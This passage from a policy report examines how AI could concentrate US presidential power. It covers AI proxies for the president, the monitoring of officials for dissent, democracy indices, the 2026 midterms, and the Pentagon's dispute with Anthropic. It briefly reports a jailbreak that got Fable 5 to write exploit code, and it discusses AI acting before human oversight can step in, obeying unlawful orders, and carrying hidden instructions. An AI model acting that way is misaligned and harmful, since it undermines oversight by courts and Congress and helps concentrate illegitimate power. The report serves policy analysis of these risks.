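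As with SAVE, however, detection is only part of enforcement, because officers still have to find and arrest people. A president who wanted power might also prefer to enforce the law selectively rather than treat everyone alike. If the government knew of some violation by almost everyone, the president could choose which opponents to prosecute.

**Information dominance.** Government propaganda used to need writers, time and money, but AI can produce personalised messages for every citizen at almost no cost. The First Amendment does not limit this, because the Supreme Court has held that it does not restrict the government's own speech. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a scandal breaks in 2027 and the White House sends fake local crime statistics to a worried parent in Ohio and tells a student next door that the investigation violates due process. Rozenshtein says Chinese authorities have already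 used a system from the company GoLaxy to suppress protest movements in Hong Kong and influence elections in Taiwan.

In the scenario, social media companies also hide news of court rulings and congressional hearings at the government's request. The government speech doctrine would not justify forcing them to do this, so the president would need willing companies as well as AI. It is also uncertain how many people such messages would persuade.

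Congress and the courts can restrain military and intelligence operations only if they learn about them in time and understand them. Secrecy already makes this difficult, and the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence. Judges also tend to defer to the government on military questions. AI makes operations harder to understand, because even its designers cannot fully explain its decisions. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this combination of government secrecy and unexplainable AI a "double black box". AI also acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

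Rozenshtein illustrates this with a foreign cyberattack at 3:47 a.m. Within three minutes, an American AI system has disabled the attacker's air defences and disrupted its power grid. The president hears about it at breakfast, and leaders in Congress learn of it from CNN. The example shows Congress losing power but not the president gaining any, since she took no part in the decision. Whoever wrote the system's standing instructions had more influence over the outcome than she did.

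The fifth mechanism, using AI as a proxy for the president, is the most relevant to power concentration. Presidents have time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, and officials decide the rest. Officials may also delay, misread or quietly resist instructions. President Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders and nothing would happen.

Rozenshtein proposes that a White House could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict the president's view on any question, including ones the president had never considered. Agencies would have to check each memo or draft rule against the model, and staff would keep it accurate by showing the president a sample of its decisions. The same technology could search employees' messages for signs of dissent. Federal workers have little legal privacy at work, and unitary executive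 theory would justify the control. The dismissal rules of 2026 would make such monitoring more powerful, since a model could look for "subversion of presidential directives".

Rozenshtein's main evidence that AI has begun to enforce presidential control is weak. His lecture states as fact that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation, and used AI to judge their weekly accomplishments. Musk denied that AI was used to judge the accomplishments. In December 2025 Rozenshtein said he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got.

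If the fifth mechanism worked, it would strengthen the other four, because a president could apply emergency powers or enforcement priorities in every agency at once, without waiting for officials to agree.

Rozenshtein says none of this requires artificial general intelligence, because today's tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough. He cites Project Maven, a military AI system that lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. His argument also doesn't depend on Trump. He describes presidential power growing under both parties, often with the help of new technology. Lincoln directed generals by telegraph, and Roosevelt, Kennedy and Reagan used broadcasting to address the public directly. He says every administration since Nixon's has claimed broad executive authority, though he finds the second Trump administration's expansion "breathtaking".

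### Would a presidential model work?

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who studies presidential power, put several objections to Rozenshtein. He doubted that a model could learn a president's wishes well enough to act on them. During a US attack on a boat off Venezuela that September, the military struck the boat a second time, and Trump later said he would not have wanted that. Goldsmith asked whether a model could have known this in advance. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. But he replied that AI only has to represent the president better than the present officials do, and that the best opportunities are in routine decisions that no political appointee has time to watch.

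Goldsmith also pointed out that presidents learn from their officials. Discussion between agencies brings up facts the president didn't know, and a model trained only on the president's past statements would miss them. A sensible president might therefore want models trained on trusted experts at several levels, which would leave people with more influence than a single presidential model would. Rozenshtein agreed that this was possible but thought it would still strengthen the president.

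Goldsmith asked whether the argument assumed that researchers would solve the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems reliably do what their users intend. Rozenshtein said it assumed only that AI would be better aligned with the president than human employees are. AI could meet this lower standard on average and still pose a different risk, because one faulty model could make the same mistake in every agency, while civil servants make many separate mistakes.

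Goldsmith was very sceptical that the US government had the competence to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted that complete control was unlikely that soon. He expected progress first in narrow areas such as asylum, where a model could score every application and the White House could adjust how strict the scoring was. He added that even a 10% increase in presidential power would matter a great deal to lawyers.

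These concessions make the claim more plausible but less relevant to the rankings. A system that scores asylum applications would give a president real power over asylum seekers, but it would not let the president escape Congress and the courts or replace the people needed to seize a state.

Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, accepts that AI could concentrate presidential power but expects it to happen differently. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that using AI to send information up to the president would change more than using it to send the president's preferences down. He imagines a central model in the Oval Office, connected to specialised AI agents that draw on classified and unclassified data. Such a model might have advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. DiNapoli considers it inevitable because company executives and the president's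 subordinates already use AI to make decisions.

Few existing rules would limit a president's use of AI, because most restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. DiNapoli identifies some legal constraints. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and a records law might require the White House to keep its AI model's inputs and outputs. The Constitution may also forbid a president from handing certain decisions to a machine.

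DiNapoli's model would improve a president's knowledge, but officials could still refuse to carry out the resulting orders. It would do less than Rozenshtein's to remove the need for human cooperation, unless the president used it to find out who was resisting. DiNapoli also warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber, which could make a president's judgement worse.

### The democratic argument for presidential control

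Goldsmith's most basic question was why any of this should count as a step towards dictatorship, since voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. He suggested that if the AI obeyed the law, it would only be a more effective version of the unitary executive.

The Supreme Court relied on the same democratic principle in *Slaughter*, reasoning that officials must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people. Supporters of the decision give examples of agencies that nobody seemed to control. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued a small Oklahoma company for four years over an alleged product hazard. After an administrative judge sided with the company, the commission cancelled the ruling so that other companies could not rely on it,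 and eventually dropped the case.

Rozenshtein thinks this argument leads to an absurd conclusion. If democracy requires every official to reflect the president's wishes, then a machine that applies those wishes to millions of decisions would be the highest form of democracy. He prefers a view in which the president, Congress and a partly independent civil service together represent the public. Congress is elected too, and it wrote the job protections that the administration is trying to avoid. He also doubts that the AI would meet Goldsmith's condition of obeying the law, because researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that and Congress may not require it.

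The democratic argument is a good reason not to treat presidential control as a power grab in itself. A president who directs every official but obeys the courts and can lose a fair election does not have unchecked power. But the argument depends on those checks, so it is weaker for a second-term president, who cannot run again, and weaker still if the government can use AI to flood voters with propaganda.

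### A research agenda on AI in the executive branch

In May 2026 Rozenshtein returned to the subject in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe et al. 2026), written with Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI. They start from the hypothesis that, without new safeguards, AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts. One reason is that data centres and models are easier to control centrally than millions of skilled people. Another is that a president can decide to use them more quickly than a divided Congress can.

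They identify four risks. AI systems may carry out unlawful orders that an employee would refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution. AI systems will not leak evidence of abuses unless designed to. They may act before a court can intervene, and it may be hard to prove that the government was behind something an AI system did online. The first two risks matter most for AI-enabled coups, but they are not inevitable because they depend on how the systems are designed.

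Much of the agenda concerns what different designs could achieve, such as whether government AI could report abuses to Congress automatically or comply with court orders without waiting for an official to act. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask how Congress could check that a system has no hidden instructions, and whether citizens should be able to sue for damages when the government uses AI to violate their rights. Another of their questions is which kinds of bureaucratic delay protect liberty and which merely waste time.

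They do not oppose AI in government, and some of them want it to have a large role. They acknowledge that advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed the executive branch. They cite recent strains on American checks and balances as reasons to doubt that the country is ready for an AI-driven expansion of executive power, but their hypothesis does not depend on those strains.

### The office and the person who holds it

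Rozenshtein's argument gives a reason to rank the office of US president higher, whoever holds it, although he does not rank presidents against other actors. He told Goldsmith that the White House could adjust an asylum model to reject everyone under Trump or accept everyone under a President Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He suggests that people judge any new presidential power by imagining that the other party holds it. Smith (2026), a supporter of *Slaughter*, also emphasises the office, writing in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the decision gives the removal power to "any president".

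An argument about Trump's motives is different because it relies on what he has said and done, and it would be much weaker once he left office. A ranking that lists only "the US president" can combine this argument with one about the presidency itself, so readers can't tell whether the ranking should change after an election.

The events of 2025 provide different evidence for each argument. Trump's dismissal of Slaughter is little evidence of unusual motives, since Roosevelt also fired an FTC commissioner without giving a legal cause. But the Supreme Court's decision gave every future president more control. Comey's dismissal could be stronger evidence about motive. She alleges that the government fired her because her father, the former FBI director James Comey, is an opponent of Trump, or because of her own perceived politics. If true, this suggests a willingness to use the removal power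 against personal enemies. Her case would raise the presidency's ranking only if higher courts overturned the ruling that favoured her and accepted the stronger version of the theory.

Rozenshtein said that someone could make a version of the argument about the presidency for China, Russia or North Korea, because every ruler depends on subordinates who may not obey. Obedient AI would help all of these rulers, so the argument does not rank American presidents above foreign autocrats. American presidents might gain more from obedient AI than autocrats would, because they face more resistance, but they would also start much further from unchecked power.

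Rozenshtein's lecture weakens Aschenbrenner's case for ranking the US government low, because AI could replace the officials who refuse illegal orders even if no law changed. But the lecture is not evidence that a ranking shifted in 2025. Rozenshtein had published no earlier ranking to compare it with, and he uses DOGE as an example, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

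## How far checks on the president weakened

Aschenbrenner's low ranking of the US government in 2024 depended on American institutions restraining the president. Whether they still do affects the government's opportunity to concentrate power, and researchers try to measure this every year. The main measures all show that checks on the president weakened in 2025, but they differ on how much, and none yet covers the midterm elections of November 2026.

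### The main measures

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is an international research project that scores 179 countries. It asks specialists about features of a country's politics, such as whether the legislature investigates the executive, and combines their answers into indices. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, civil liberties and the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive. Freedom House, an American non-profit, publishes its scores in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Its analysts and advisers score each country by answering 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, each worth up to four points. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports the July 2026 round of a survey that since 2017 has asked political scientists to rate American democracy.

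| Measure | Raters | Scale | Before Trump's second term | Since then | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | Usually five or more experts per question | 0 to 1 | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025 (68% interval) |
| Freedom House | Analysts and advisers | 0 to 100 | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | No range published |
| Bright Line Watch | Political scientists (568 in July 2026) | 0 to 100 | 67 (November 2024) | 53 (April 2025), 60 (July 2026) | 95% intervals around each average |

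The US lost about a quarter of its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index in a year and fell from 20th place to 51st. V-Dem has more than 25,000 yearly scores going back to 1789, and only 36 of them show a steeper one-year fall. Most of the American decline came from weaker limits on the president and less freedom of expression. In V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the score for limits set by Congress fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for limits set by the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The experts' rating of how far other bodies oversee the executive dropped from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. By that standard, Congress had become unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the administration.

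Freedom House lowered the US score by just three points, to 81. It deducted one point for the president's assumption of powers that belong to Congress and for gridlock in Congress, which had been getting worse for years, and the others for weaker safeguards against corruption and for reprisals against political speech. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), the US tied with Bulgaria for the sharpest fall among countries rated Free. But the US had already lost nine points since 2005 under presidents of both parties, and its score is still far above Russia's 12 and China's 9. Figures compiled by Pew Research Center show that the US score from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, also fell slightly, from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10.

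The results differ partly because the indexes count different things. Freedom House covers many freedoms that changed little, such as worship and public assembly, and it can only add or subtract whole points. V-Dem gives more weight to checks on the executive, so its index is more useful for judging the opportunity to concentrate power.

The political scientists' ratings fell quickly and then partly recovered. The July 2026 average was 60, close to their recent rating of Poland (63) and well below the United Kingdom's (83). When Bright Line Watch asked them to choose a description of the US system, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks, and only 3% thought the checks were strong.

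### Comparison with seven other countries

Scores measure how much a country has changed but reveal little about its leader's methods. In *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Carrier and Carothers (2025) compared Trump's first seven months with the records of leaders in Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Türkiye. In all eight countries, including the US, they saw "executive aggrandizement", in which an elected leader gathers power step by step and weakens whatever could restrain it.

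They described checks on the president weakening in the US at three levels. Inside the executive branch, Trump dismissed inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in their own agencies, and removed officials who had helped investigate events in his first term. He also tried to make the executive dominant over Congress, the courts and the states. Congress's auditors found that the administration had illegally withheld money three times, and by July 2025 it had been accused of defying the courts in a third of more than 160 lawsuits. Outside government, the administration pressured news organisations, law firms, universities and charities.

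Trump's emphasis on the executive branch was unusual. Most of the other leaders already controlled their own branch when they took office, or could easily gain control of it, so they started with courts and legislatures. Viktor Orbán's party won 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and used them to change the constitution and weaken the Constitutional Court. In El Salvador, a legislature controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party removed every judge on the constitutional court in 2021. Trump had no majority of that size, and the US Constitution is hard to amend. He publicly attacked judges, delayed or ignored some of their rulings, and bypassed Congress instead of passing laws through it. Jair Bolsonaro treated Brazil's Supreme Court in much the same way. Carrier and Carothers also thought Trump's use of federal funding to coerce universities and other institutions was distinctive.

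Carrier and Carothers found that Trump had moved faster than most of the other leaders, and on more fronts at once. V-Dem's data also show a rapid decline. The US fell as far from 2023 to 2025 as Hungary did in more than four years under Orbán, and as India and Türkiye did in about a decade under Narendra Modi and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. But in August 2025 Carrier and Carothers judged the damage less severe than in most of the other countries, because Trump had not rewritten the rules. The Supreme Court has since changed one rule in his favour by letting presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

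A blog post by a member of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the research on AI risk, took a similar view. Thing of Things' *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025) called the subversion of democratic norms "shockingly rapid" but less dire than in other backsliding countries, and cited a forecast of a 10% chance that the US would no longer be a democracy by 2030. The post discusses advanced AI separately, and argues that the Trump administration would regulate it badly. It does not mention the possibility that a president could use AI to escape the remaining checks.

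### Are the raters biased?

Expert ratings could reflect the experts' own politics. The Liberty Nation opinion piece *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* makes this objection to Bright Line Watch. Ratings may also follow the news. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that in the survey that ran from December 2025 to January 2026, the first responses averaged 60, but the average fell after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The operation did not change any American court or election law, but some experts may have seen it as a sign that the US president faced few restraints.

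V-Dem replies that several experts rate each feature independently, so a large fall usually means that several of them saw the same change. This protects the score from one eccentric rater, but if most of them share a political bias, averaging their answers would preserve it.

But dislike of Trump alone is unlikely to explain the results. The Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.08 in 2017, his first year in office, and by 0.18 in 2025. If the experts were only recording their opinion of him, that opinion would have had to be much worse the second time. Experts were also more positive than the public about some things. In July 2026, 81% of the political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch said that American elections were mostly or fully free of fraud and manipulation, compared with 62% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans. The political scientists' overall rating of 60 was almost the same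 as the Republican public's 59.

Federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors reached a similar conclusion, rating the rule of law at its lowest level in at least a decade, according to UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026). Bright Line Watch helped run that survey too, so it is not fully independent.

Bright Line Watch found that the experts' forecasts of harmful events tend to be too pessimistic, and now adjusts for this. Nobody can check the experts' ratings of the present in the same way, because no later event shows whether a rating of 60 was correct.

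Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, more than in his whole first term, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. The House of Representatives held 362 votes, its second-lowest total since 2001. These figures are consistent with a shift of power towards the president, but a narrow and divided majority would have passed few laws even under a president who didn't want more power.

A better test uses events that researchers chose in advance. In December 2025, Bright Line Watch and the forecasting site Metaculus published a list of 37 possible threats to democracy, with written criteria for deciding whether each had happened. By August 2026, 11 had occurred since the start of 2025, four of them before the list was published. For example, the White House had directed agencies to target at least three prominent critics, and a court had held part of the executive branch in contempt.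 Metaculus had not recorded the president or another official telling federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order, which would have been a much more serious breach. People can still disagree about whether an event meets the written criteria. Human forecasters gave such an order a 19% chance by the end of 2026, while one AI forecaster gave it 67%, partly because it interpreted past events differently.

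There is good evidence that checks on the president weakened, but it is uncertain by how much. One index fell by 0.18 and another by three points, and these drops cannot both be exact measures of how much easier it became for a president to escape control.

### Checks that held

Courts stopped several of the administration's more serious attempts to extend its power. A federal judge permanently blocked most of an order that would have made voters prove their citizenship and imposed federal rules on how states count votes. Freedom House reports that Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles against the wishes of California's governor and prepared to do the same in Chicago and Portland, but gave up in December 2025 after a series of court defeats. Four judges ruled that his orders punishing law firms were unconstitutional.

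These checks were often slow or incomplete. The Supreme Court repeatedly let disputed policies continue while lawsuits went on, and some law firms made deals with the administration instead of fighting. Congress did less than the courts, although its members pressured the administration into restoring funding it had withheld from the inspectors general's council.

The 2025 scores contained less new information about elections than about any other check on the president. V-Dem asks its experts about election quality only in election years, so its 2025 score still relied on the 2024 vote. In a press release by V-Dem (2026), Staffan Lindberg, one of the project's leaders, called the midterms "a critical test" and warned that the US would fall further if election quality also declined.

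### The midterm elections of 2026

Two reports gave reasons to expect an unfair election. *USA* (2026), published the day before the vote by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, described a "tilted field". States had redrawn congressional districts for partisan advantage, the federal government had collected voter data and run error-prone citizenship checks, and local election workers faced threats. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October, rated elections "under pressure" and put government accountability and media freedom in its worst category.

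The president's party still lost, with Democrats winning control of both houses of Congress, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). An early count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 53 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents. Democrats take control in January 2027.

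In September, the political scientist Frances Lee predicted that the midterms would follow their normal pattern. In an interview after the election, *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she said that if anything she had been too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and Republican losses were roughly in line with past midterms under such unpopular presidents. Some of the redrawn districts backfired. Republicans in North Carolina designed a map to win 11 of the state's 14 seats, but spread their voters so thinly that Democrats looked likely to win 10. Losing candidates had generally conceded by the time she spoke, though some very close races were undecided.

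Lee also pointed out that Trump had accepted the results and congratulated the Democrats. The Fulcrum's *Protecting Democracy* (2026) reported on 24 November that he had later used social media to cast doubt on the results. Nothing suggests that his posts changed the outcome.

This result is strong evidence that Trump and his party had not entrenched themselves by November 2026, because a government that could fix elections would be very unlikely to allow such a large defeat. It is weaker evidence that the election was fair, since a party can lose in a landslide despite an unfair advantage that would have decided a close race. Trump's own office was also not at stake. Republicans lost the House in the 2018 midterms too, and two years later Trump tried to overturn his own defeat.

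Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, drew a much bolder conclusion the day after the vote, writing in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (McFaul 2026) that any further attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions would now fail. The new Congress can investigate the administration, refuse to pass its budgets and, in the Senate, reject its nominees. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in a full House, so Democrats cannot pass a law over Trump's veto without Republican votes. Most of what Trump did in 2025 did not need new laws. Okafor (2026) was less hopeful than McFaul, arguing in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy* that American democracy "still remains in the red" despite the result.

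Other countries' experience partly supports the optimists. V-Dem reports that about 70% of comparable declines have been reversed, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. In Poland, however, recovery began when voters replaced the government in 2023, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. The political scientists surveyed in July expected the US rating to reach 72 by 2032 if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, but to fall to 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump did.

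### The same office with more capable AI

The midterms worked as a check because many people did their jobs. Local officials ran the vote, judges had blocked federal interference, and losing candidates conceded. Their behaviour is little evidence of how well elections would check a future president with AI that could replace such people.

Election officials would be hard for a president to replace with AI because they work for states and counties, which run American elections. A White House that filled federal agencies with obedient AI would still not control the vote count in North Carolina. It would need force, willing state officials or a way into the voting systems to overturn a result there. AI could help it use force or get into the voting systems, but either would be a much larger step than automating a federal agency.

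The checks that weakened in 2025 will probably not all recover together. Oversight by Congress fell the most in V-Dem's data, in large part because Republicans controlled both houses and chose not to challenge a Republican president. That should change in January 2027. But the president's new removal power will remain unless the Supreme Court reverses itself, and the inspectors general Trump removed will not return just because Congress has changed hands. These checks within the executive branch are also the ones AI could most easily remove. The next president could therefore face a hostile Congress and independent courts, but command an executive branch less able to resist than the one Trump took over in January 2025.

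## Ties between technology companies and the US government

Private companies build the most capable AI models, so a president who wanted obedient AI in every federal agency would have to get it from one of them. How much power a president could gain from AI therefore depends partly on whether these companies would cooperate and whether they could refuse. The largest of them moved closer to the government in 2025, but their later conflicts with it are better evidence of how much power each side has over the other.

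### The ties of 2025

| Date in 2025 | Event | Sum | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a plan for AI data centres, at the White House | $500 billion over four years | Private investors |
| June and July | The Defense Department awards AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Up to $200 million each, $800 million in total | Defense budget |
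| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | No overall sum | Not applicable |
| 22 August | The government agrees to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel | $8.9 billion | Grants already awarded to Intel |

Stargate was by far the largest of these, but the government did not pay for it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank joined Trump to announce the venture, which would build data centres for OpenAI. Trump offered to speed up construction with emergency declarations. He gained no formal control over OpenAI, but a government can speed up or delay the permits and electricity that a project of that size needs. The lab leaders around Trump were not united even in his first week back in office. Musk, who had just started at DOGE, publicly claimed that Stargate's partners did not have the money.

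The Defense Department's contracts set a maximum payment but don't guarantee it. Anthropic signed its contract in July, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026). The contract's $200 million limit is about 0.02% of investors' $965 billion valuation of the company in May 2026, as reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The money alone gave the government little leverage over Anthropic. However, a contract also lets the buyer cancel and lets the supplier set conditions on how the buyer uses the product.

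The AI Action Plan mainly offered regulatory favours, including quicker permits for data centres, fewer federal rules and help with selling American AI abroad. It also told agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias", which gives whoever judges bias some power over the models. Companies benefit from favours like these but also come to depend on the officials who can withdraw them. In August the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences.

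Owning shares in Intel gave the government limited control over the company. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Trump had already demanded, two weeks before the deal, that Intel's chief executive resign. The deal mattered more as a precedent, because a president turned grants from a programme created by Congress into shares on terms he had negotiated himself.

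Several people also moved from the industry into official posts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Michael Kratsios, who had worked at Scale AI, became Trump's science adviser, and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, took charge of research at the Pentagon. In June the Army commissioned four people from the industry as part-time officers, including senior executives of Meta, Palantir and OpenAI. Posts like these give influence to individuals, and a president can usually end that influence by dismissing them.

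### Three readings

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the industry is using its closeness to government and the fear of China to gain public support and escape regulation. On this reading, the companies are capturing the state. If so, the government would usually give way when it disagrees with the largest companies, and officials who came from the industry would protect it.

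The second reading is that the state is gaining control of the companies. If so, companies will give way, those that refuse will lose much more than a contract, and each company's treatment will depend on its relationship with the president.

The third reading is that these ties are ordinary industrial policy and procurement during a contest with China. Governments have long bought weapons from private companies and subsidised industries they consider strategic. Much of the money for Intel came from a law that President Biden signed in 2022. If this reading is right, disputes would be about price, performance and security, rules would apply equally to similar companies, and the usual penalty for refusing the government's terms would be losing the contract.

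Companies and the president may also gain power together at the expense of everyone else. An article in Just Security about a later executive order on AI argues that, in Trump's second term, people should look at how the industry and the White House are jointly empowered. The ties of 2025 do little to distinguish between these three readings, since contracts, subsidies and friendly appointments would be expected under all of them. Cases where companies and the president wanted different things are more informative.

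### Musk's break with Trump

In early 2025 Musk had more influence over the government than any other lab leader. He had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, and he led DOGE. He left the government at the end of May and attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill, saying it would increase the national debt. On 5 June Trump wrote that ending Musk's government contracts and subsidies would be the easiest way to save money. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, withdrew the threat within hours, and wrote the following week that he regretted some of his posts. In July Congress passed the bill, which ended tax credits for electric car buyers.

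Musk's failure to stop a bill that hurt his own company is strong evidence that he had not captured the government. But Trump did not carry out his threat to cancel Musk's government contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. xAI received its Pentagon contract less than six weeks after Musk's quarrel with Trump, and by November Musk was again a guest at a White House dinner.

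Musk's best protection was probably SpaceX, because the government had no adequate substitute for its rockets, while it had several for Grok. If so, a lab leader can resist a president only while the government cannot easily replace what their company supplies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a blog post based on a later court opinion. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company agree within three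 days.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's current name for the Defense Department), he argued that a limit to lawful uses does not protect people where the law is out of date (Amodei, 2026). The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because current AI was too unreliable to control them, though he thought they might one day be essential to national defence.

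Amodei said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would exclude the company from military work as a danger to national security. He said it had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove its limits. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

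On 27 February Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and news came of a deal between the Pentagon and OpenAI. The same day, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the law allowed a much narrower restriction, on the use of Claude in work for the department itself. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition, because the US was engaged in major combat operations. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it could replace the company, but not immediately.

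Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's broad order to contractors. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim.

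The majority's reasoning supports part of the procurement reading. In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An army has good reason to avoid a tool that its supplier could disable during an operation. The fear also matters for power concentration because a chief executive who could stop a war would have a great deal of unelected power. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and left such decisions to the military.

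But the state-control reading explains the government's penalties better. An ordinary buyer with this worry would end the contract and find another supplier. It would not usually threaten to force the supplier to change its product, or tell other companies to stop doing business with it. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, many times the maximum value of its contract.

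On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

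### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was a public version with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

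The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which every model the company tried could reproduce that code, including its own smaller models and two from OpenAI. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others could check it. If the result is correct, the jailbreak alone did not justify treating Fable 5 differently from models already on sale.

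The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department told Anthropic in a confidential letter that it now needed a licence. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to nearly all foreigners. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the user never receives the model. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers, a risk Anthropic has also warned about. Another company sued on 23 June. A week later the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

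Anthropic objected to the order from the start, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But when the controls ended, the company made an important concession, promising officials early access to its most advanced models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for government testing and research. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder if investors feared that the government might switch off its products again.

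Some observers saw the order as part of the earlier quarrel. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was less worried about the model than eager to hurt a company it disliked. But OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, was also asked to limit a release. On 26 June, at the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration allowed a full release in early July. Stratfor reported that OpenAI did not want this process to become the long-term default.

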